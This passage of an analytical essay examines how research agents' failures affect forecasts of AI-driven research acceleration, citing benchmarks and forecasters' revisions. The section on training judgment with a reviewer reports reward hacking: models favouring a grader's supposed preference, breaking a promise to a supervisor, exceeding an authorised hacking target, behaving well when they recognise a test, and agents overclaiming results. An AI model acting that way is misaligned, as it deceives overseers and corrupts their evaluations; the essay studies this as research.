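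In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and a first draft. The paper's discussion adds reservations about the model itself. Some algorithmic improvements may pay off only in larger training runs, so a company that stopped adding chips would get less out of them. But a company short of chips would also have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, and few have looked hard so far. Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may be better training data, which might be harder to keep improving. Politics could also intervene, as it did in the first three months of 2026, when local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

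The calibration leaves out the economic loop that GATE includes, in which better AI brings in money for more chips, and this omission works in the opposite direction. The economic loop is slower, but its strength adds to that of the research loop. If the research loop's strength really is 0.6, the economic loop has to supply only 0.4 for progress to accelerate without further help.

### Where agents' failures act

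Not every agent failure lowers x. Since x measures how much research effort changes from one model to the next, a failure that wastes the same fraction of each model's effort cancels out. Suppose agents do nearly all the research and poor backtracking halves what they achieve. If the next model is twice as useful but still loses half its effort, research effort still doubles. Research is slower at every stage, which delays takeoff, but the feedback loop is as strong as it would be without the failure. While people still do much of the work, the same failure does lower x, because it reduces AI's share of the total.

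A failure that fades as models improve raises x for a time. If the share of effort that agents waste falls from 50% to 20% over ten index points, that alone multiplies useful effort by 1.6. This adds nearly 5% per point, about a third of what the threshold requires. The boost ends once little waste is left to remove.

Failures that leave a step to people weaken the loop most. As models speed up the other steps, the human step takes up a growing share of the remaining time. By Amdahl's law, a better model then eventually saves hardly any time, and x falls towards zero.

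Anthropic has published some evidence on whether judgment is such a step. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, but on 129 moments that Anthropic deliberately chose because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed the model the work up to that point and had another Claude model judge whose next step was better. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Still, the models' scores on the first set have been rising, so this kind of judgment is improving.

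Progress on scored work has been much greater. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't translate directly into faster research. But they suggest x may be high for verifiable tasks and low for open-ended ones, in which case a single average would hide the difference.

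### Narrow and broad capabilities

If agents help mainly with work that a program can score, AI research could speed up without AI becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which determine AI's value in the wider economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration of algorithmic efficiency includes only narrow capabilities, because only those feed back into research.

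Accelerating algorithmic progress makes broad capabilities accelerate too only if the gain from each improvement doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. If each doubling adds 4 points to broad capability in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, broad capability rises by a constant 4 points a year even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. The gains could shrink like this if broad capabilities depended on data that faster research doesn't supply.

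An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell open-ended research from work on a problem that people have already defined. AI agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of a performance gap it closed, where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

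Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to come before broad acceleration, if either happens. They think narrow progress could then spread. For example, agents that are only trying to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. A takeoff forecast therefore needs separate dates for when algorithmic progress accelerates and when AI far exceeds humans. The doubling measured at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence about broad capabilities.

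### Growth spurts

Even narrow acceleration may not last, because AI is likely to help with some parts of training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. In their example, training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI helps improve only A₂. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, each process accounts for half the cost and A is 1. The table shows what happens as A₂ improves.

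| A₂ | A | Rise in A from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

A hundredfold improvement in one process less than doubles overall efficiency, and no improvement in it can raise A above 2. The feedback also weakens as the process improves. Suppose AI helps so much with the second process that the loop would have a strength of 4 if every gain passed through to A. Only half of each gain passes through at the start, so the strength is 2 and A₂ accelerates. By the time A₂ has tripled, only a quarter of each gain passes through and the strength has fallen to 1. Overall efficiency has risen by just 50% at that point, and it has already stopped accelerating because each gain in A₂ now raises it by less.

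A spurt can also end because a process reaches its natural limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

The paper cites a July 2026 measurement of returns running out in this way. In a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. An agent found its first improvements for much less, but its progress had nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on code that many people had already optimised, so agents might keep making progress for longer on newer problems.

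The acceleration at Anthropic could also be a temporary growth spurt. It has lasted about a year, and the public evidence doesn't show which parts of training have improved. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If one process becomes the limit, improving it will raise overall efficiency far more than before. In the last row of the table, doubling A₁ would nearly double overall efficiency, while doubling A₂ again would raise it by half a percent.

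## Which failures are likely to yield to scaling

A failure that shrinks with each new model strengthens the feedback loop for a time, whereas a failure that persists may leave a step to people for years. Forecasters who expect a failure to shrink often say that it will yield to scaling, which can mean four different things:

- Developers train a larger model. The improvement comes with the next generation, and compute-centric models already allow for it through effective compute.
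- Developers use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. This helps only if the grader can tell which attempts are better.
- Users let an existing model reason for longer before each step. They can do so today, but each step costs more.
- Engineers improve the scaffold. That may take only days or weeks and requires no new model.

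Four tests help to predict whether any of this will remove a particular failure:

1. Newer models show the failure less often than older ones on the same tasks.
2. A single model shows it less often when it reasons for longer.
3. A program or a reviewer can tell cheaply whether the failure has occurred, which gives developers a signal to train on.
4. The failure occurs in several scaffolds. If it disappears when engineers change the scaffold, nobody needs to wait for a better model. If it doesn't, a better model is probably the only cure.

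Comparing model generations is expensive when the task is a whole research project. A study needs about 58 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure rate from 50% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. With the shadow evaluations' budget of $3,000 in model calls per run, comparing two models would cost up to $350,000, plus the cost of grading 116 papers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cheaper tasks that require some of the same abilities.

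### Eight models on the same tasks

AutoResearchEval provides the widest comparison. Fei and colleagues gave its 100 tasks, 70 open-ended and 30 with a target score, to eight combinations of model and scaffold. For seven of the 45 failure patterns, the table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the AI judge found the pattern.

| Failure pattern | Claude Opus 4.8 | Range for all six models in Claude Code | GPT-5 mini in Codex | Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI |
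|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts away from the goal | 4 | 4–21 | 2 | 5 |
| Gives up early | 7 | 6–23 | 44 | 17 |
| Persists with a dead end | 11 | 11–28 | 27 | 20 |
| Considers only a narrow set of hypotheses | 25 | 12–25 | 35 | 28 |
| Uses a measure that doesn't fit the task | 64 | 64–74 | 71 | 64 |
| Claims too much | 86 | 72–86 | 69 | 88 |
| Leaves a known flaw uncorrected | 84 | 82–92 | 87 | 60 |

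Among the six models in Claude Code, drift varies about fivefold and giving up early about fourfold, so a better model can evidently reduce both. Persisting with a dead end varies less, and leaving a known flaw uncorrected hardly varies at all. Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to leave fewer known flaws uncorrected, but it may have noticed fewer, since the judge found that it failed to challenge its own work in 55 runs, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8.

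Because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying weakness lies in the models and not in any particular scaffold. Their evidence for this is thin, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so a gap in that scaffold could also explain why those six left known flaws uncorrected at similar rates.

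Fei and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the software. An agent writes a review of its own work, but nothing in the system forces it to act on that review. If the agent writes that its result is uninterpretable, the scaffold could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. Fei and colleagues did not test such a rule. They doubt that stronger models alone will stop making unsupported claims, because the agent already has both the report and the data and only needs to compare them.

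### What more reasoning and other scaffolds changed

Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on both their questions without reasoning in the pilots and with extra-high reasoning in the main runs. Without reasoning, the agents only skimmed the literature and handed in barely readable papers within a few days. The researchers considered these papers too weak to ask Africa and Nguyen to grade. Reasoning improved the agents' reading and writing, but the same failures appeared in both sets of runs.

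The comparison is confounded because the researchers also revised the scaffold after the pilots, for example by adding the rule about exploration time. They tentatively expect more reasoning per step to help further, but do not expect more time or money to help much.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves, provides a cleaner comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning in two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 35.2% without reasoning and 62.7% at the maximum, with a dip to 17.5% at the low setting. The other scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level with this scaffold,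 so extra reasoning made little difference when the model kept its memory.

Some apparent failures of judgment in long research runs may also be memory failures. Memory can't explain all of them, since the agents in the shadow evaluations made their worst decisions in the first fourteen hours, when they had little to forget.

The best scaffold for one model may be a poor one for another. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a published study from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent now solves all 39 tasks in the corrected version and that several others solve 38. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in the Codex scaffold but only 51% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent but 82% in a third scaffold, OpenCode.

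Such mismatches would soon disappear if agents could repair their own scaffolds. Claude Fable 5 failed to repair the scaffold for Kirgis and colleagues, even though it had the pilot results, the full log and OpenClaw's documentation. This was only one attempt, and Anthropic's limits on the model's research abilities may have handicapped it.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports more success with a scaffold that people designed. The paper covers two research systems whose experiments differ in cost by a factor of almost a thousand. Both had been losing information over time and had stopped finding new directions. The new scaffold checks each experiment before it runs, keeps a memory between jobs, and makes the agent reframe the problem when progress stalls. Across the two systems, recall (the share of relevant items among the top six results) rose 1.82-fold and a coherence score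 rose 2.1-fold. The software can use scores like these to detect when progress has stalled, but an open-ended project has no such score.

### Instruction drift

Drift is the most likely of the five failures to disappear, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Developers can train against it easily because a program can check compliance with many instructions, such as a page limit. Models are also getting much better at finding information in long texts. On a retrieval test with up to a million tokens, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

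Scaffolds are also changing in ways that should make compaction lose fewer instructions. In Codex, Astra can now keep notes that carry over when its context fills up and search the earlier text for anything missing from the notes. This feature was experimental when OpenAI launched the model.

Better memory won't help if an agent remembers a rule but decides it no longer matters, as may have happened with the rule about exploration time in the shadow evaluations. But a scaffold can enforce many rules whatever the agent decides, for example by rejecting any paper longer than nine pages.

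### Use of time and money

Stopping too early should also become rare soon. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up early in only 6 of its 100 runs in AutoResearchEval. A scaffold can also restart any agent that stops with resources left, as in the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues note that people restarted GPT-5.5 by hand on PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents train small language models.

Allocating a budget well is harder. In one AutoResearchEval task, the final score was the average of six sub-problem scores. The agent scored −12.1 on one sub-problem and noted that this was the main thing holding it back. After one more failed attempt, it spent the rest of its effort on a sub-problem where it had already beaten the target. This raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79 and the average by 0.07. Halving the shortfall on the worst sub-problem would have raised the average by 1.0.

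An agent also has to know which of its results are sound in order to decide how to use its next hour. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents, running models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and none was better than random guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers can train models to report confidence accurately on tasks with known answers, so this weakness may shrink. For now, there is good evidence that agents will soon use their whole budgets, but much less evidence that they will spend them on the right things.

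### Backtracking

The best evidence on whether models learn from failed attempts comes from a board game, and that evidence changed greatly within a few months. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. One playthrough of the tested part takes a person two to four hours. The models played up to 30 times and could take notes, and only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted.

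Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve during the test, and they stayed far below an experienced player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. They also experimented very little. A player builds a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the models used their favourite type of deck in at least half of the playthroughs meant for learning. Opus 4.8 experimented less than its predecessor Opus 4.1, which tried four to five times as many decks. A detailed strategy guide helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Kirgis and colleagues cited this test in support of their own findings.

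Newer models learn from practice. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's current page for the benchmark, reports that in one version of the test Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models gained two to three. At the end of July, gains on the same measure had been zero or negative. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Progress was just as fast on another strategy game, Slay the Spire, where Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months.

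This removes one reason to think that models can't learn from failure, but it doesn't show that they will restart a research project. The game restarts automatically after each playthrough, so the agent never has to decide to give up. A researcher has to make that decision, often without a clear sign that the approach has failed.

A scaffold could make the decision instead, for example by regularly giving the question to a subagent whose context excludes the earlier attempts. Some evidence suggests that scaffolds already make a difference. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench, and in 14 of them the agent ran out of time while making one unsuccessful repair after another. Eight of these 14 occurred in OpenCode and none in Codex.

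Backtracking will probably keep improving on tasks where failure is obvious, and the evidence for that is reasonably good. The evidence that it will improve on whole projects is weak, because nobody has repeated the shadow evaluations with the models that learned to play the game.

### New ideas after a setback

Recent models also seem better at finding another approach. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to drop wrong guesses about the rules and think of new ones. Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. OpenAI lists a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the improvement may have come within one generation, although the two models may have been run with different settings.

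Astra also surprised Epoch AI in the game Earthborne Rangers by working out how to use one card to avoid much of the difficulty, as the best human player had done. Earlier models had played the card without discovering its full value. Epoch AI has since banned the card so that the test measures learning in general rather than the discovery of a single trick.

In both games, a bad plan fails visibly and the player has to try something else. But a researcher can respond to a failed experiment by adding a caveat and claiming less, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, and the paper will look more careful. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't capture how open-ended the real world is.

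AutoResearchEval provides no evidence that stronger models consider a wider range of ideas in research. Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall, but it considered only a narrow set of hypotheses in 25 runs, compared with 12 for GLM-5.2. Fei and colleagues argue that this weakness is harder to fix with software than an ignored flaw, because software can't flag a hypothesis that the agent never wrote down. A scaffold can still require new hypotheses when progress stalls, but the model has to supply them. The failure may well shrink as models improve, but most of the evidence for this comes from games.

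### What success in mathematics shows

AI's results in mathematics are the strongest evidence that models can do original work. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and contributed to two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, one term of which had not changed for over 80 years.

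Someone who expects research taste to improve quickly can point out that finding such proofs requires many of the skills the research agents lacked. A mathematician has to choose a promising route, notice when it leads nowhere and try another. A model that could only repeat standard arguments would not have improved on decades of work by specialists.

Checking a proof settles whether an attempt has succeeded, so the model doesn't need to judge that, and large numbers of attempts become far more useful. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 300 attempts with a perfect checker give a 95% chance of finding at least one success. If the checker is replaced by a reviewer who accepts every good result and 10% of the bad ones, the 300 attempts yield, on average, 3 good results and about 30 bad ones that look just as good. An accepted result picked at random would be good only about 9% of the time.

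People had also judged these problems worth solving. A proof therefore shows that a model can search well when it has a clear goal and a reliable check. It is much weaker evidence that the model can choose a question or decide when an experiment is convincing.

GPT-6 Astra has nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, but when Hong tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's own work, it still fell short of the standard of an employee. Owen and Bye also conclude from early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research.

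### Training judgment with a reviewer

If checking makes the difference, developers could try to build a reliable checker for research. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, and the same may be true of AI. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of such a gap between producing and judging research, because their review subagents rejected every draft in fifteen rounds of revision. A developer could use a reviewer like this as the grader in reinforcement learning and reward a model for papers the reviewer accepts.

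The plan depends on the reviewer's ability to tell good papers from bad ones, and two bad papers aren't enough to show that ability. If a reviewer rejects everything, every paper gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. The reviewers in the study were also too lenient. Most of the subagents' verdicts were "weak reject" on papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. A fair test would mix strong and weak unpublished papers and compare the AI's verdicts with those of experts.

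The reviewer wouldn't have to be perfect, since human reviewers aren't. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the committees' errors were independent and equally common for good and bad papers, each committee was wrong about 15% of the time. A model would then need roughly twice as many graded papers to learn as much as it would from a perfect reviewer, which is expensive but possible.

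A reviewer's errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose that one in ten of the model's papers is good, and that the reviewer accepts 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. The reviewer would then accept 26% of the model's papers. If the model learned to write only good papers, that rate would rise to 80%. If its research stayed the same but its bad papers became persuasive enough for 90% of them to be accepted, the rate would rise to 89%. Training would therefore reward persuasiveness more than better research, and persuasiveness may also be easier to learn.

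There is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can push models this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain coding style while its developer or user preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. Comparing the code from each pair showed that later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did.

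The effect also appeared beyond coding style, in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had far more influence on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. A research agent with the same tendency might report a failed experiment honestly only when it expected the reviewer to reward honesty.

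To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards. In one, the tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, which had developed a weaker habit of cheating, that tendency changed far less.

Developers can reduce some of this behaviour. On a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But a model that optimises for its grader's approval may behave well because it recognises the test, so a good score doesn't show that the tendency is gone.

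Replacing the reviewer with a numerical score would not solve the problem either. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent had to learn from data how to solve a family of equations. It found the exact solution to one of them in the task description, submitted it, and never read the training data. Fei and colleagues recommend checks that the agent doesn't control. For example, a developer could base the reward on whether a larger experiment confirms the result. Persuasive writing would not help the agent earn that reward, but determining each reward would use up experiment compute and take longer.

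Progress in research taste will probably depend on how much time and how many resources an experiment needs to show that a choice was right. A choice between two experimental designs is easy to score this way, and models have become much better at designing experiments in the past year. The choice of a research question may take months to prove right or wrong, so models will probably improve at it more slowly. The evidence for this difference is still weak, because very few studies have graded open-ended research by the latest models.

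## From parameters to dates: a worked forecast

A forecaster can estimate how much poor backtracking slows research and guess when developers will fix it. A short calculation then turns these two judgments into a date. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

A milestone needs six years of progress at the pace AI research would have without any help from AI. Agents double that pace while the failure lasts and raise it sixfold once developers fix it. If the fix comes after one year, that year delivers two years' worth of progress, and the remaining four years' worth takes eight months. The total is 1.7 years. In general:

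T = t + (6 − p × t)/6 = 1 + t × (1 − p/6)

T is the time to the milestone in years, t is the time until the fix, and p is the pace until then. If the fix never comes, T is 6/p. The table also includes the case where agents with the failure speed up research by only 20%.

| When developers fix the failure | Years to the milestone if the pace is 2 until then | Years if the pace is 1.2 until then |
|---|---|---|
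| Immediately | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After one year | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| After two years | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Never | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% on the last three cases | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Counting from the start of 2027, the two means fall in March and October 2029.

How much a failure delays the milestone therefore depends on how fast research goes despite it and on how long it lasts. Each year of waiting for the fix delays the milestone by eight months at a pace of 2 and by almost ten months at 1.2. Because these delays are similar, a forecaster who is sure of an early fix needn't worry much about the current pace. If the fix never comes, the milestone arrives two years later at a pace of 1.2 than at 2. Doubling the weight on "never" to 40%, and splitting the rest evenly, adds about two months to the mean at a pace of 2 and almost seven months at 1.2.

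Changing the sixfold pace has only a modest effect on the means, because most of the waiting happens before the fix. A fourfold pace gives means of 2.4 and 3.0 years, and a tenfold pace gives 2.0 and 2.5.

### What the example leaves out

The pace in the example jumps once and then stays constant. In a takeoff model, it would rise as AI improved, and it could fall if companies bought fewer chips or ideas became harder to find. Failures also tend to fade gradually. Agents have several failures, so fixing one may not be enough to reach the sixfold pace. If two failures each independently have an 80% chance of disappearing within two years, the chance that both do is 64%.

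The example also treats the date of the fix as independent of the pace of research. If the fix comes from better models, slow research delays it. Suppose the fix requires two years' worth of unassisted progress. At a pace of 2, developers reach it in one year, and the milestone still takes 1.7 years. At a pace of 1.2, they reach it in 20 months, and the milestone takes 2.3 years instead of 1.8.

Some milestones can't be reached without the fix. A Superhuman AI Researcher must match the research taste of the best human, so an AI that never learns when to abandon a project would not qualify, however much it sped up the rest of the work. For such a milestone, the "never" row has no date, so the mean is undefined, but the median with the same weights is 2.3 or 2.6 years.

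### Adjustments outside the model

Published forecasts rarely account for each failure separately. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, run the AI Futures Model with their own parameters, then use their judgment to adjust the resulting dates for what the model omits.

In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had also forecast a later date than the model behind *AI 2027*, which put a superhuman coder in December 2028. His median then was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Kokotajlo's intuition, by contrast, suggested earlier dates than the new model gave. He mostly deferred to the model, but kept some weight on his sense that the Automated Coder was less than five years away.

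In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

In August, the AI Futures Project compared forecasts of when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on extrapolating task horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's inputs for a simplified uplift method show how sensitive the date is to how useful agents are now. He estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, an uplift of 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. His lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from METR's experiment with developers. From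 that starting point, the growth takes 44 months, and the date moves to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo then made his date one month earlier, because comparing actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario suggested a slightly earlier date. Lifland again lengthened his timelines to account for unknown mistakes and data.

Their colleague Brendan Halstead came closest to addressing the problem seen in the shadow evaluations. He thought "epistemics and alignment" might hold back the Automated Coder. Weaknesses in these areas have already reduced uplift, so a trend in uplift partly includes them. But if technical skill can't make up for these weaknesses and improves faster than epistemics and alignment do, the trend will bend downwards. Partly for this reason, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of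 his simulations, because the model leaves out steps in real research that have to happen in sequence.

The August update does not list the shadow evaluations, published the month before, among the reasons for its changes. The new evidence about judgment that did change the parameters was favorable to AI. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on verifiable tasks, and Lifland responded by raising the rate at which AI's taste improves by about a tenth. So the forecasters adjusted for a measured strength on scored tasks but left the weakness described on open-ended tasks to a general allowance for the unknown. That is understandable, since only the strength was quantified, but it will tend to make forecasts too early if the weaknesses are real and hard to measure.

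### The November revision

The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three versions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

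They then changed their forecasts considerably. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now every author expects one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These dates come from several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste linearly gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the existing model and keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-times speed-up in May makes the dates later, because it rules out many of the simulations with the fastest growth.

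Discarding simulations that don't match an observation is a good way to learn from it if both the model and the observation are right. When the model gave the observation less than a 4% chance, one of them may well be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure like this half the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and one time in ten if it were lower. Someone who gave the larger speed-up a 4% chance beforehand should then raise that to only 17%. Someone who already distrusted the model and started at 20% should go to 56%. Lifland and colleagues consider the possibility that the model was wrong and list possible explanations, but they reached no firm conclusion about which is right.

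The observation is uncertain too. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

In the worked example, the November evidence makes a research pace of 2 more credible than 1.2, at least for well-defined tasks. It doesn't show that anyone has fixed the agents' failures, because an agent that never restarts a hopeless project can still double the pace of research if people choose the projects.

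### The case for a smaller revision

Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are changing their minds too quickly. One of his objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. By his calculation, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. He expects that experiment compute did grow faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

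He also doubts the large productivity gains that staff report. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. In the model he uses, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He thinks the true effect is only a little larger.

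The OpenAI answers are a better guide than an emoji poll because people considering a trade have to think about what they would lose. But the answers compare the newer model with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed and understate the total speed-up. The companies may also differ.

The example's two paces, 2 and 1.2, roughly span this disagreement. Choosing one pace over the other moves the milestone by about seven months under the 40/40/20 weights, and by two years for someone who thinks the failures are permanent. Measuring the current speed-up therefore matters most to those most sceptical about a fix.

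Tadepalli's other main objection is that an AI that surpassed all human AI researchers might still need data from other fields before it could surpass the experts in them. METR's report has no evidence on that step. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% forecast, but it doesn't affect the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

Other commentators fall on both sides. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, simply extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He points out that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move the dates a lot.

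### How earlier forecasts turned out

The usual reason for expecting agents' failures to disappear quickly is that forecasters have kept underestimating AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. But it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

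Todd was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

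Todd's worst miss is the most relevant to research agents. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected this in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. People now make a similar argument about the gap between engineering and research judgment.

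Ajeya Cotra also had to revise a forecast within weeks. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and in February, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6's result, she raised that to over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon, reported in November, is about a working week, which is above her January guess but well below her February one. The year isn't over, and METR has changed its tasks, but so far her correction looks larger than her original error. Despite raising her horizon forecast, she kept her probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at around 10%, because that would also require surprising progress in research judgment and creativity.

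The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, twice the best result when the survey opened.

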